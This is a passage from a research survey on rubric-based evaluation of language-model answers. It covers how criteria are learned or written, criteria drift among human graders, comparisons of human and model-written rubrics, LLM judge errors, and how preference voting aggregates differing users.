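C = ½ log det(I + EᵀE / (ε²|R|))

Here E contains the vectors, |R| is the number of criteria and ε is a tolerance. Suppose ε is 1 and every vector has length 1. The determinant is 2 for a single criterion. Adding an exact duplicate leaves it at 2, while adding an unrelated criterion instead raises it to 2.25. Adding a duplicate of either of those two unrelated criteria then lowers it to about 2.22. A new criterion that mostly repeats the others can therefore lower the score, and the method uses this to decide when to stop.

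On a set of human preferences, the coding rate stopped rising at the sixth batch and the method ended after the seventh. By then it had used 70 pairs, or 1.5% of the data, and produced about 60 criteria, which a model grouped under five headings. The next table shows average accuracy on four benchmarks of answer pairs. Inverse Constitutional AI is an earlier method that also extracts written principles from preferences.

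| Judge model | No rubric | Five example pairs in the prompt | Inverse Constitutional AI | Auto-Rubric |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 81.8% | 79.3% | 84.5% | 84.6% |
| Qwen3-32B | 82.5% | 81.5% | 83.5% | 86.3% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 86.3% | 85.2% | 87.8% | 88.9% |

Xie and colleagues stress that the smallest of these judges, using 70 pairs, beat a reward model of the same size trained on 26 million pairs, which averaged 82.0%. But another reward model from the same family averaged 90.9%, higher than any judge in the table. The comparison also doesn't count the judge's earlier training, which had already taught it a good deal about what people like.

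It is harder to tell whether the method learns anything particular to the people who gave the preferences. Qwen3-8B averaged 84.4% with criteria learned from GPT-4's scores, almost as high as with criteria learned from human choices. Both sources probably lead to the same general advice about good answers, and the benchmarks mostly reward that advice. The check on each criterion is also lenient, because an irrelevant criterion picks the right answer from a pair half the time and the model gets several attempts. Even so, checking the criteria added 0.3 points on one benchmark and 2.3 on another, compared with revising them without a check.

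*Auto-Rubric as Reward* (2026) applies a similar procedure to multimodal generation, with a vision-language model as the judge. In both versions, the learned rubric applies to every request. It can include a general preference for concise letters, but it won't include the tenant's two-sentence limit unless someone adds it.

### Writing criteria while grading

Shankar, Zamfirescu-Pereira and colleagues (2024), in *Who Validates the Validators?*, gave people EvalGen, a program for writing criteria and grading outputs together. It is for developers who run one prompt on many inputs. GPT-4 reads the prompt and suggests yes-or-no criteria, which the developer can edit, delete or add to. Developers who prefer to look at outputs first can start by grading five or more, then choose criteria.

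GPT-4 then writes several possible checks for each criterion, either as computer code or as a prompt for an LLM judge. While it does this, the developer marks outputs as good or bad. EvalGen keeps the check that best matches these grades. If c is the share of bad outputs that a check catches and f is the share of good outputs that it wrongly fails, the match is

alignment = 2c(1 − f) / (c + 1 − f)

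Shankar and colleagues compared EvalGen with an older, fully automatic system. For product descriptions, EvalGen's four checks caught 73% of the bad outputs, while the older system's nine caught 49%. Both wrongly failed 39% of the good ones. On medical transcripts, both caught only 33% of the bad outputs, though EvalGen used three checks and the older system used five. The researchers had chosen EvalGen's criteria themselves, so they next watched other people use it.

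Nine practitioners who had built products with language models each had up to 40 minutes to write checks for a prompt that extracts well-known names from tweets and describes each one in a sentence. They thought aloud as they worked through 100 outputs.

Grading changed the participants' criteria. Five of the nine wanted to add criteria when they saw a new kind of mistake, and five reinterpreted criteria they already had. Two began by failing any output with an entity that was not a proper noun. After seeing how often this happened, they wanted to require only that most entities be proper nouns. One of them also said twice that they had marked an output as bad only to stay consistent with earlier grades. Shankar and colleagues use the term "criteria drift" for this problem, in which people need criteria to grade outputs but change those criteria as they grade.

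Some of this drift happens as people make a vague rule precise. All the participants had a rule against hashtags, but they understood it differently. If a tweet contained "#Nike", one wanted the output to leave Nike out, while another wanted it to include Nike without the symbol. Both received the same check, which looked for the hashtag character. When participants were asked whether EvalGen's checks matched their grades, their answers ranged from 1 to 6 on a seven-point scale, with a median of 4.

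Shankar and colleagues doubt that more time would settle people's criteria, because new outputs keep raising new cases. Nine sessions of about an hour can't establish that they're right. The researchers also supplied the task, so the participants may have started without a firm idea of a good answer. Someone who has to send the letter to a real landlord may have clearer requirements.

### Better criteria or a closer fit to the sample?

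A changed criterion can be better or worse than the original. Suppose the tenant reads three drafts, one of which threatens legal action, and realises that he doesn't want threats. Adding this criterion will make his rubric better for judging future drafts. But if all three drafts have five sentences and he relaxes his two-sentence limit to five, he has lowered his standard to match the drafts he happened to see, and a long letter will pass even when a short one is available. The change to the proper-noun rule looks more like the second case.

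Ashktorab, Johnson and colleagues (2025), in *EvalAssist*, observed that people's criteria can become tied to the material in front of them. Fifteen IBM employees wrote criteria for judging summaries, the inclusivity of office party invitations, and answers from a human-resources chatbot. They did each task twice, once scoring answers separately and once comparing them in pairs. After each attempt, they saw an LLM judge's verdicts and explanations and could revise the criteria until they were satisfied. They ran 131 evaluations, about 1.5 per task.

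When participants scored answers separately, their most common revision was to make a definition more specific (37% of changes). One participant's final criterion for a summary was that it describe a dress worn by Vivien Leigh, with its price and date, which is useless for judging summaries of any other article. Ashktorab and colleagues recommend showing people varied examples so that their criteria apply more widely.

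In a request-specific rubric, though, mentioning the dress may be right, because the rubric only has to work for new answers to the same request. It fails when it depends on the particular answers its author saw, for example by requiring a phrase that one good summary happened to use.

Participants also disagreed about what made an invitation inclusive. Some thought it should mention many holidays, while others thought it should mention none. One interpreted inclusivity as keeping the gift exchange within a $40 budget. An evaluator using criteria learned from one of these people would misjudge invitations for another.

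Some participants changed their own expected verdicts after reading the judge's explanations. One said the judge had been more accurate and had exposed gaps in a quick assessment. Changing a verdict this way can correct a careless grade, but it can also raise agreement only because the person gives in. Agreement among judges is also a risky goal. In *Agreement Without Alignment* (2026), a model clarified rubrics without using human ratings, and LLM judges then agreed more with one another but no more with people.

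### Experts, lay users and models

Szymanski, Gebreegziabher and colleagues (2026), in *Designing Staged Evaluation Workflows for LLMs*, separated the criteria people write before seeing models' answers from those they write afterwards. They recruited five dietitians, five mathematics teachers, and ten lay users who had previously sought help with nutrition or mathematics. Each participant received three requests from one field, such as a request for dietary advice for Crohn's disease. Participants wrote criteria for each request, read three models' answers, and then revised or added criteria. Five language models did the same.

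Before seeing any answers, the experts wrote criteria that drew on professional knowledge. One dietitian wanted recommended cereals to have less than 20% of the daily value for added sugar. Lay users cared more about plain language and layout, and the models' criteria mostly restated the request. The table gives the average number of criteria per participant or model on four nutrition topics. The "after" columns count only new or revised criteria, so a lower number doesn't mean anyone dropped earlier criteria.

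| Topic | Experts, before | Experts, after | Lay users, before | Lay users, after | Models, before | Models, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Understandable answer | 0 | 4.2 | 0.6 | 1.8 | 1.2 | 0.4 |
| Visual formatting | 0 | 1.4 | 1.8 | 1.6 | 0.4 | 0.2 |
| Safety of the diet | 1.2 | 2.0 | 0 | 0 | 1.2 | 0.2 |
| Follow-up questions | 2.6 | 0.6 | 0 | 0.4 | 0 | 0 |

Some of the experts' additions filled real gaps in their criteria. After an answer recommended potentially harmful diets, a dietitian added that answers should not include the paleo diet or carb cycling. Other additions only described features the answers already had. When answers had headings and bullet points, both people and models began to ask for clear structure. The models rarely identified what an answer lacked, so criteria they write after reading a flawed answer may allow its flaws.

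Szymanski and colleagues therefore ask how much of the change is genuine drift and how much is a response to those particular outputs, like a model that fits its training data too closely. Their design can't separate the two, because everyone working on a request saw the same three answers and nobody applied the revised criteria to new ones. They advise experts to write criteria before seeing any answers and check for omissions later, while lay users can contribute when they test the product. This advice is sensible, but the study didn't test whether criteria written in this order lead to better judgements.

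There is also some evidence that experts' criteria can stabilize. *Key Considerations for Domain Expert Involvement in LLM Design and Evaluation* (2026), an ethnographic study, reports no major structural changes to the criteria after experts used the chatbot themselves. Before using it, they had edited the criteria directly and compared sample answers with an LLM judge's ratings, so they may have already made their main revisions.

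### Do people's judgements change over time?

A larger study, *Scientific judgment drifts over time in AI ideation* (Zhang, Wang and Chen, 2025), measured how much people's ratings of the same text changed between two rounds. In each round, 63 researchers rated seven research ideas, with the rounds typically about three weeks apart. They rated every idea on eight qualities, such as originality and clarity, and gave it an overall score from 0 to 10. They were not told that one idea, written by a person, appeared in both rounds.

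The overall scores for the repeated idea were only moderately reliable, at about 0.59 on a scale where 1 is perfect consistency. Reliability was 0.60 for originality but only 0.28 for clarity. Zhang and colleagues describe this as drift, though the scores showed little sign of moving in one direction. The average score rose by 0.44 points, with a 95% confidence interval from −0.12 to 1.01. Individual scores were so noisy that a change of less than about 4.4 points could be chance. The importance people gave to each quality stayed stable, which is encouraging for attempts to learn criteria because a person's priorities may last longer than any one of their scores.

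The researchers also tested whether learning from the first round helps, by fitting an LLM evaluator to those ratings and using it to choose ideas for the second round. The apparent improvement disappeared once they adjusted for how much each person's score for the repeated idea had changed. But that adjustment relies on one noisy score per person in each round, and on average 2.78 of the six AI-generated ideas were the same in both rounds, so the study could easily have missed a modest improvement. It also gave participants the eight qualities in advance, so it couldn't detect new criteria like those EvalGen's users wanted to add.

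People may also change a rating because they have learned something. In *Stayin' Aligned Over Time* (2026), eight people used language models for two weeks and reassessed answers about 44 hours after first rating them. Some changed their minds after running the code or trying advice such as a recipe. Ratings of trust showed the clearest shift in one direction. A failed recipe is new evidence about the answer, so these revisions don't suggest overfitting. A rubric learned only from first impressions would not reflect that evidence.

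### Setting criteria before or after seeing outputs

A small sample makes it easy to find criteria that fit by luck. Suppose the tenant grades five drafts as good or bad, and a model proposes 60 yes-or-no criteria that have nothing to do with his taste. If each criterion matches each grade with a probability of one half, the expected number that match all five grades is

60 × (1/2)⁵ ≈ 1.9

So about two worthless criteria would match every grade by chance. With ten graded drafts, the expected number falls to 0.06. Real criteria are not random, but people and models that try to explain a few grades face the same problem.

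Settling the rubric beforehand avoids this, but may leave out faults that nobody expected. *Online Rubrics Elicitation from Pairwise Comparisons* (2025) gives some evidence that such omissions matter. During training, its method compared the model's answers and added criteria for errors or good qualities that the original rubric had missed. This improved results on separate benchmarks by up to 8 percentage points over training with human-written rubrics alone. New criteria are especially useful in training because the model may start making mistakes it didn't make when people wrote the rubric.

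People can combine the two approaches by writing down what they already know they want, grading a varied sample, revising the criteria, and then testing the final version on outputs they haven't seen. They should also regrade the earlier outputs, since the old grades reflect the old criteria. If they keep the original list, they can check whether the revisions helped.

Researchers have built parts of this procedure. The user study in *Evalet* (2025) applied participants' revised criteria to separate outputs with the same kinds of evaluation error the participants had been trying to fix. *Data-Prompt Co-Evolution* (Lee and Kahng, 2026) describes a system that responds to each failure by generating similar cases for the user to label. It adds these cases to a test set and checks every later version of the prompt against that set. In a study with 16 people, the system led to more detailed instructions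 and larger test sets than a baseline system did. But the same cases guide and test the revisions, so a final check still needs fresh examples.

That is practical for a company that will use a rubric thousands of times. For a single letter, the tenant would probably spend longer grading a second batch of drafts than writing the reply himself.

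## Do machine-written criteria match what people require?

A rubric can lead to a bad verdict in two ways. Its criteria may be wrong, for instance if they require the tenant's letter to state the current rent. Or the judge may misapply correct criteria, for instance by passing a five-sentence letter on "Is two sentences long". The first error has to be fixed in the rubric and the second in the judge.

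Researchers can separate the two problems by changing the rubric and the judge independently. In *RubricBench*, Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) had both people and Gemini judge 100 pairs of answers, using either a human-written rubric or one that Gemini wrote. The table shows how often each judge picked the answer people had preferred.

| Judge | Human-written rubric | Gemini's rubric |
|---|---|---|
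| People | 92% | 61% |
| Gemini | 83% | 54% |

On these 100 pairs, Gemini was much worse at writing criteria than at applying them. Replacing its rubric with the human one added about 30 percentage points, whether Gemini or a person was judging. Replacing Gemini with a person as the judge added only 7 to 9. With a sample this size, each percentage could be off by up to about ten points, but that can't explain a difference of 30.

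### Human and machine rubrics on hard pairs

The full RubricBench has 1,147 pairs from existing preference benchmarks. More than a third are general chat, and the rest concern coding, science, instruction following and safety. Zhang and colleagues kept a pair only if it was difficult in at least one of these ways:

- The request combines several requirements, some of which may be unstated.
- The answer that people rejected looks better, because it is at least 1.5 times as long, has better formatting or sounds more confident.
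- Judge models made at least two kinds of reasoning error when they evaluated the answers.

Two annotators independently wrote criteria for each request without seeing the answers. A senior reviewer then merged their lists and kept only the criteria they agreed on, usually four to six yes-or-no questions. These include requirements that the request only implies, such as rest breaks and accessible routes on a walking tour for elderly people.

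The main experiment kept each judge and its prompts the same and changed only the rubric. These are some of the pairwise accuracies:

| Judge | No rubric | Its own rubric | Human rubric |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 40.2% | 46.7% | 73.4% |
| DeepSeek-v3.2 | 38.8% | 57.8% | 84.9% |
| GPT-5.1 | 51.5% | 54.6% | 82.9% |
| Gemini-3-Flash | 56.4% | 58.0% | 85.3% |
| Gemini-3-Pro | 57.3% | 60.4% | 82.5% |

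DeepSeek improved a lot when it wrote its own rubric, but the stronger judges gained only two or three points from writing theirs. The human rubric added another 22 to 28 points for every judge, and it helped Gemini-3-Pro nearly as much as GPT-4o-mini.

Generating more criteria did not close the gap with human rubrics. When GPT-4o-mini used 32 sampled rubrics instead of 4, its accuracy fell from 48.0% to 46.8%, while Gemini-3-Flash stayed at about 57%. Asking the models to revise their rubrics changed accuracy by one percentage point or less. But using two criteria picked at random from the human rubric raised Gemini-3-Flash's accuracy to 75.4%.

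The choice of hard pairs limits what these figures show. DeepSeek's 38.8% without a rubric is well below the 50% expected from guessing, so the pairs evidently mislead judges, as LLMBar's adversarial pairs do. Some were included because judge models reasoned badly about them. This probably widens the gap, since it favours pairs on which a model's criteria for a good answer differ from people's. A rubric has less room to improve accuracy on ordinary pairs. Qian and colleagues' judge was right on 87% of RewardBench's chat pairs without one.

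The human rubrics also had an advantage because Zhang and colleagues spot-checked some of them, for safety and reasoning tasks, against other models' answers. They did not check the machine-written rubrics this way.

### When the rubric rewards a guess

One request in RubricBench reads "120000 for 30 year what will be the savings". It doesn't give an interest rate or say whether the person will save 120,000 once or every year. These gaps change the result enormously:

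- One deposit at 3% a year: 120,000 × 1.03³⁰ ≈ 291,000
- One deposit at 5% a year: 120,000 × 1.05³⁰ ≈ 519,000
- A deposit every year at 3%: 120,000 × (1.03³⁰ − 1) / 0.03 ≈ 5.7 million

One answer asks for the missing rate, while the other assumes 3% and calculates the savings. The human rubric requires an answer to point out the missing information, avoid calculating with guessed figures and ask the user for the real ones. The first answer meets all three criteria and the second meets none. The model's rubric requires a correct calculation under whatever assumptions the answer makes, so the second answer passes and the first fails because it contains no result. The judge applied this rubric correctly and chose the answer that people had rejected.

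The human rubric is also open to dispute, since the annotators were guessing what the user wanted. An answer might give the result at 3% as an example and then ask for the actual rate. This would break the rule against guessed figures, but many people would find it more useful than the question alone.

The gap was widest on safety, where Gemini-3-Flash judged 25% of the pairs correctly with its own rubric and 91% with the human one. The machine-written rubrics tended to cover the content the user had requested but not whether the model should refuse, so a proper refusal could fail while an answer that complied passed every criterion.

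### Are the extra criteria wrong?

Zhang and colleagues also compared the machine-written criteria with the human ones. Five methods of generating rubrics recovered only 26% to 54% of the human criteria, and 54% to 76% of the criteria they produced matched nothing in the human rubric. The paper calls the unmatched share the "hallucination rate", a term that overstates the problem.

Suppose a model writes four criteria for the tenant's letter: "Is two sentences long", "Clearly refuses the rent rise", "Has no spelling mistakes" and "Mentions the rent". The human rubric has five criteria, including the model's first two. The model has recovered 40% of the human criteria (2/5), and its hallucination rate is 50% (2/4). But correct spelling is a sensible requirement, and the human author may have thought it too obvious to write down.

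The matching is also strict. Two criteria match only if they would accept and reject essentially the same answers, so "Is short" would not match "Is two sentences long". A model did the matching, and people agreed with it on 79% of a sample of 200 criteria.

In another test in the paper, Claude Haiku 4.5 rated how necessary each criterion was to the request. It gave the lowest rating, meant for irrelevant or invented requirements, to 18% of the machine-written criteria and 10% of the human ones. These ratings are a model's opinions, but they suggest that most unmatched criteria are relevant to the request, even though the annotators didn't consider them essential.

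Expert rubrics can also cause a mismatch. *FinAutoRubric* (2026), a study of rubrics for financial research, reports that the expert rubrics in one benchmark list many facts that the query does not request. A model that leaves out these facts may have read the query correctly.

### Learning the missing criteria from choices

In *Support Vector Rubrics*, which came three months after RubricBench, Sun, Li and colleagues (2026) almost closed the gap by learning criteria from people's choices. They argue that models tend to write criteria for good answers in general, such as clarity, which both answers in a close pair will meet.

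Their method uses about 36,600 examples in which people preferred one answer to another. A model proposes criteria that distinguish the two answers, and the useful ones go into a shared bank. The method then looks for pairs that the current criteria rank wrongly or only just correctly, writes new inferior answers that are hard to tell from the preferred one, and adds criteria that catch them. For a new request x, answer a's lead over answer b is

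F(x, a, b) = Σ αᵢ(x) × wᵢ × zᵢ(a, b)

where zᵢ shows which answer does better on criterion i and by how much, wᵢ is the criterion's general importance, and αᵢ(x) is its relevance to this request. Only the six highest-ranked criteria count. The method picks them from the request alone, before it sees the answers.

The same judge model reached 59.0% accuracy on RubricBench with its own rubrics, 82.8% with the learned criteria and 83.1% with the human rubrics. This is further evidence that the judge could pick the better answer once it had suitable criteria. It also shows that people don't have to write a new rubric for each request if there are plenty of human choices to learn from.

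The test result may overstate how well the method works, though, because the training data came from HelpSteer3, which is also one of RubricBench's sources. Sun and colleagues removed training examples that shared text with the benchmark, but the learned criteria may still reflect the habits of the people who labelled HelpSteer3. On safety, the method reached 83.8%, compared with 92.5% for the human rubrics.

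### What happens when an answer passes every criterion?

Researchers often compare a generated rubric with an expert one by checking whether they rank the same answers similarly. But two rubrics can produce similar rankings without requiring the same things. If one model writes better answers than another in every respect, almost any rubric will rank it higher.

Skalnes, Price and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Rubric Generation with Interventional Transfer*, proposed a more direct test in October 2026. It has three steps:

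1. Have a model answer the request, and score the answer on the expert rubric.
2. Ask the same model to change as little as possible so that the answer passes every criterion in the generated rubric.
3. Score the edited answer on the expert rubric and see what changed.

A second version edits the original answer to fail every generated criterion. The two measures are

Q⁺ = (expert criteria passed after − passed before) / expert criteria failed before

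Q⁻ = (expert criteria failed after − failed before) / expert criteria passed before

Q⁺ is therefore the net share of the expert's complaints that the edit fixed, and Q⁻ is the net share of the things the answer got right that the edit broke. Researchers can also edit the answer to meet or violate the expert rubric and measure how its score changes under the generated rubric.

As an example, take the tenant's five criteria as the expert rubric. Reply A, the long letter with the placeholders, passes three of them and fails on length and on being ready to send. Suppose a generated rubric requires the letter to be polite, give a reason for refusing and contain no placeholders. To pass it, a model adds a reason and removes the placeholders. The letter is now ready to send but still too long, so

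Q⁺ = (4 − 3) / 2 = 50%

To fail the generated rubric, the model makes the letter rude and leaves the placeholders in. The letter now fails on length, readiness and tone, so

Q⁻ = (3 − 2) / 3 ≈ 33%

Skalnes and colleagues applied this to 105 HealthBench queries, using the physicians' criteria as the expert rubrics. GPT-5.6-Terra wrote and edited the answers. Opus-5, DeepSeek-V4-Flash and Qwen3.8-27B each generated rubrics.

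| Edit to the answer | Effect on the other rubric |
|---|---|
| Pass every generated criterion | Fixed 11% of failed expert criteria with Opus-5's rubrics, with no significant gain for the other two |
| Fail every generated criterion | Broke 55% to 70% of the expert criteria that the answer had passed |
| Fail every expert criterion | Broke 40% to 65% of the generated criteria that the answer had passed |

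The usual comparisons had not revealed this difference between improving an answer and damaging it. All three generators had middling scores on them, with few significant differences. Even here, Opus-5's 11% was significantly better than Qwen's result but not significantly better than DeepSeek's.

The results are fairly encouraging for monitoring but discouraging for optimisation. If a company changes the prompt of its health chatbot and the scores on generated rubrics fall sharply, the answers have probably become worse by physicians' standards too. But a developer who keeps revising answers until they pass every generated criterion may leave most of the faults a physician would notice.

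One likely reason is that a strong model's answer already meets the obvious requirements, which both rubrics contain. The requirements it misses are more specialised, and the two rubrics agree less on those. On a similarity scale from 0 to 9, generated criteria that answers passed scored about 4.5 against their closest expert criterion, while those that answers failed scored about 3.5.

The edits also differed in size. Making an answer fail every generated criterion cut it to 42% of its length on average, and deleting more than half of an answer would lower its score on almost any rubric. Edits for a single criterion are a better test because they left at least 92% of the text. When the model edited an answer to meet one generated criterion it had failed, no expert criterion improved in 82% to 87% of cases. When the model made an answer fail one generated criterion it had met, no expert criterion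 got worse in 47% to 57% of cases. So the difference remains with smaller edits, but a generated rubric is less sensitive to small faults than the 55% to 70% figures suggest. The pattern did not hold for answers by two of the other models tested, Sonnet 4.6 and Grok 4.20.

*Rubricon* (Tkachenko, Goh and colleagues, 2026) describes a way to find what a generated rubric leaves out. A model writes an answer meant to pass every criterion, and a reviewer who hasn't seen the rubric lists what the answer still lacks. The method turns these omissions into new criteria. Like Shen and colleagues' method, it also removes criteria that favour a weaker model's answers, along with any that an evasive answer could satisfy.

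Across several benchmarks, Rubricon's rankings of answers agreed 9% more closely with rankings from expert rubrics than the best alternative method's did. This doesn't show whether answers edited to pass Rubricon's criteria would also satisfy the experts, because it only compares rankings. The reviewer is also a language model and may miss the same specialised requirements as the model that wrote the rubric.

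### Using a checklist only when the judge is unsure

If some generated criteria are irrelevant or misleading, it may be better to use them only when the judge's verdicts are inconsistent without them. *Are Checklists Really Useful for Automatic Evaluation of Generative Tasks?* (Furuhashi, Nakayama and colleagues, 2025) tested this by having a judge compare two answers ten times without a checklist, five times in each order. If enough verdicts differed from the majority, the judge compared the pair again with a checklist. With a threshold of three, for example, it used a checklist after a 7–3 split but not after a 9–1 split.

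GPT-4o generated the checklists in six ways, and eight judge models used them, giving 48 combinations. On LLMBar's pairs, using checklists selectively improved accuracy significantly in 20 of the 48. The paper does not say whether the baseline was no checklist or a checklist for every pair. When the judges instead scored single answers from 1 to 5, no combination showed a significant benefit.

The 20 successes came from only four of the eight judges. GPT-4o and Gemma-2-9B improved with all six kinds of checklist, Qwen2.5-7B with five and Qwen2.5-32B with three. The other four never improved significantly. No way of writing the checklists was consistently best, so a team using this method would have to test it on its own judge. These judges are also old, and a current model may be inconsistent on different pairs than they were.

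Furuhashi and colleagues removed checklist items one at a time to see which ones made a small judge model's scores differ more from people's. They read the items that increased the difference most and found over 85% of them reasonable for the request. About three quarters of the reasonable ones overlapped with criteria that people wrote for the same requests.

They suspect that the human scores are part of the problem. The experts who scored these answers agreed only loosely, with correlations of 0.35 on the easier requests and 0.52 on the harder ones. An expert might write "about 250 words" in a checklist and then pay little attention to length when giving an overall score. Alternatively, the judge, a model with only 7 billion parameters, may have applied a correct criterion badly.

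### Correct criteria, wrong verdicts

Even with human rubrics, the judges in RubricBench were wrong on at least 15% of pairs. In one case, the rubric required complete code that could replace the user's own. The judge noted that answer B did not provide this but chose B because it explained the problem better. In another, both answers failed an essential requirement, so the judge counted how many of the other criteria each one met, as if meeting some requirements could make up for failing others.

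*RUBRICEVAL* (Pan, Lin and colleagues, 2026) tests judge models on single verdicts rather than whole comparisons. In each of its 3,486 cases, a judge sees an instruction, a model's answer and one criterion that a person wrote or checked, and decides whether the answer meets it. Pan and colleagues started with about 20,700 criteria and kept only those on which four judge models disagreed. The judges then assessed each remaining criterion separately. If they now agreed, the case was labelled "easy". If they still disagreed, two reasoning models reviewed their arguments. The case was labelled "hard" if both reviewers agreed and discarded if they didn't.

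Accuracy here is the average of a judge's accuracy on criteria the answer meets and its accuracy on criteria the answer fails, so guessing gives 50%. GPT-4o scored 84% on the easy cases but 56% on the hard ones, where GPT-5.1 scored 72%, Gemini-3-Pro 83% and o3 85%. The o3 result is suspect because o3 was one of the two reviewers that set the correct verdicts.

These figures don't show how often judges err in ordinary use, because most of the original criteria caused no disagreement. When all four judges agreed in an earlier trial, they matched human annotators 97% of the time. The labels are also imperfect, since people who checked 160 cases agreed with 85% of the labels.

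The study also offers practical advice. Judges were more accurate when they considered one criterion at a time and when they reasoned before deciding:

| Judge | Whole rubric at once | One criterion at a time |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-32B, no reasoning | 61.0% | 69.0% |
| Qwen2.5-32B, with reasoning | 69.9% | 77.4% |
| GPT-4.1, no reasoning | 63.4% | 75.5% |
| GPT-4.1, with reasoning | 70.4% | 82.2% |

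The choice of judge can change a published result. When three judges checked the same answers against whole rubrics without reasoning, their scores ranged from 55% to 80%. Checking each criterion separately with reasoning narrowed the range to between 62% and 74%, but a rubric with ten criteria then needs ten calls to the judge instead of one.

Newer judges still make such errors. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (Rao and Callison-Burch, 2026) tested fast, low-priced models from late 2026 on a sample of HealthBench answers and criteria. GPT-5.6 Luna matched the physicians' majority verdict 70% of the time, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash 76% and Gemini 3.8 Flash 80%.

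Different judges make many of the same errors, which limits how well they can correct one another. Rao and Callison-Burch looked at 84 confident errors by Jev, a model that returns probabilities for the permitted verdicts and writes no explanation. On these cases, 96% of the three LLM judges' verdicts repeated Jev's wrong answer, compared with about 50% expected if their errors were independent. More expensive models from the same companies repeated the errors almost as often. Combining the judges' verdicts never improved significantly on the best single judge.

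Some of these shared errors may come from the criteria. In a collection of essays by learners of English, the human raters gave one of the top two levels in 36% of cases, while no LLM judge did so in more than about 4%. The raters had the collection's own instructions, but the judges had a version that the researchers wrote. Rao and Callison-Burch suggest that the raters followed conventions that this version did not state. If so, the judges may have applied the words correctly without knowing what the raters meant by them. But this can't be the whole explanation, because another model given the same version agreed with the raters about as often as the raters agreed with one another.

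### Predicting the verdict without the answer

Bagaria, Sundaram and colleagues (2026), in *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge*, tested whether a judge's verdicts depend on the answer as much as they should. They collected one judge's verdicts on HealthBench criteria and trained a classifier to predict them from the text of the criterion, without the conversation or the answer. The classifier's accuracy was between 80% and 88%, on a measure where guessing scores 50%. The judge was more likely to give a fail on longer criteria and on those with words like "not".

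This doesn't prove that the judge ignored the answers, because some criteria are harder to meet than others. Anyone could predict that more answers will pass "Is written in English" than "Gives the correct dose for a child of 14 kg". The classifier may have learned to recognise difficult criteria, which would not be a fault in the judge.

For this reason, Bagaria and colleagues also changed the answers while keeping the criterion the same. For each of 493 criteria, a model wrote one answer meant to meet it and another meant to violate it. The judge passed the first and failed the second in only 37.7% of pairs. Tossing a coin for each verdict would give this result in 25% of pairs. The judge gave both answers the same verdict in 44% of pairs, and in 18% it failed the first and passed the second.

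They then kept the answer and reversed the criterion. The verdict changed as expected in 16.8% of cases for one model's answers and 32.2% for another's. An unchanged verdict is not necessarily an error, because an answer can fail both a criterion and its opposite. For example, an answer that never mentions ibuprofen fails both "Recommends ibuprofen" and "Advises against ibuprofen". In most cases where the verdict didn't change, the judge had failed the answer both times.

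The judge was Qwen2.5-7B, a small, old model, and an equally small model wrote the paired answers, some of which may not have turned out as intended. The 37.7% is therefore weak evidence about a current large judge. The method is still useful, because anyone who writes a rubric can test each criterion on an answer that clearly meets it and one that clearly doesn't. If the judge can't tell the two apart, its verdicts on real answers mean little.

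### Rubrics as training rewards

Errors in any evaluator matter more when its score is used as a training reward, but researchers still report gains from training on generated rubrics. In a review of related work, Skalnes and colleagues describe two examples. In Gunjal and colleagues' *Rubrics as Rewards* (2026), training on generated rubrics improved scores on expert ones. Viswanathan and colleagues' *Checklists Are Better Than Reward Models for Aligning Language Models* (2025) replaced a reward model with a generated checklist and reported gains on standard benchmarks. In Tkachenko and colleagues' experiment, a model with 9 billion parameters did 4.5% better on HealthBench when trained on Rubricon's rubrics than on those of the strongest alternative method. Two differences between the kinds of study may explain why training helped even though minimally editing an answer to pass every generated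 criterion fixed at most 11% of the expert criteria it had failed. First, a 9-billion-parameter model probably makes more obvious mistakes than GPT-5.6-Terra, and generated rubrics cover obvious mistakes best. Second, training can teach a general habit, such as asking about symptoms, that helps with criteria absent from the training rubrics, while a minimal edit changes only one answer. The gains may therefore shrink as the model improves and its remaining faults become the specialised ones that generated rubrics miss. Its score on the generated rubrics could keep rising after real improvement has stopped, so developers need a separate set of human-written rubrics to detect this.

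## What does one overall score mean when users want different things?

Tests of rubrics and judges usually treat the answer most people chose as the right one. But a majority choice combines the judgements of people who may want different things, and so does any score a model learns from such choices.

An evaluator that is given only a request x and an answer y produces a score r(x, y). If the answer's quality depends on the user, the score should be r(x, y, z), where z is the user's context, such as what they already know and what they like. *Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) calls z "hidden context" when it affects people's judgements but isn't given to the model that learns from them. Hidden context can also come from the rating task, for example if some raters look for helpful answers and others for harmless ones.

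### Novices and experts

Suppose 60% of the people who ask a chatbot how a heat pump works are novices and 40% are experts. The values below are invented.

| Answer | Value to novices | Value to experts | Share who prefer it | Mean value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short | 0.6 | 0.2 | 60% | 0.44 |
| Detailed | 0.5 | 0.9 | 40% | 0.66 |

The short answer wins the vote, though the detailed one has the higher mean. A vote gives a novice's slight preference (0.1) as much weight as an expert's strong one (0.7). If the chatbot were told who was asking, it could give each group its favourite, and the mean would be 0.6 × 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.9 = 0.72. Leaving out z lowers the mean by 0.06 if everyone gets the answer with the higher mean, and by 0.28 if everyone gets the winner of the vote.

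The detailed answer has the higher mean whenever experts are more than 12.5% of users, but it wins the vote only when they are more than 50%. However, calculating the mean requires values that are comparable between people, and most preference data contain only choices. If the experts valued the short answer at 0.50 and the detailed one at 0.55, they would vote as before, but the short answer would have the higher mean (0.56 against 0.52). Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that no method can always recover the order of the means from such choices, however many are collected.

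### What a reward model learns from mixed votes

Developers usually train a reward model on choices with the Bradley–Terry model, which assumes that

P(a beats b) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(r(a) − r(b))))

When 60% of votes go to the short answer, its fitted score is higher by ln(0.6/0.4) ≈ 0.41. The gap is the same whether users form two groups that disagree or are all alike and nearly indifferent, each picking the short answer six times in ten. Readers therefore can't tell from the scores which kind of population voted.

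With more than two answers, Siththaranjan and colleagues show that this training ranks them by their Borda count, named after an 18th-century voting rule. An answer's Borda count is the average probability that a random user prefers it to each answer in the set:

BC(a) = (1/n) Σ P(a beats b)

The sum covers all n answers, including a itself, which counts as a tie (0.5). The short answer's Borda count is therefore (0.5 + 0.6)/2 = 0.55, and the detailed answer's is (0.5 + 0.4)/2 = 0.45.

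Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026) prove in *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* that when training has found the best scores, an answer with a higher average win rate has a higher score. This follows because the win rate predicted from the scores for each answer, averaged over its opponents, equals its actual average win rate, and the predicted rate rises with the answer's score.

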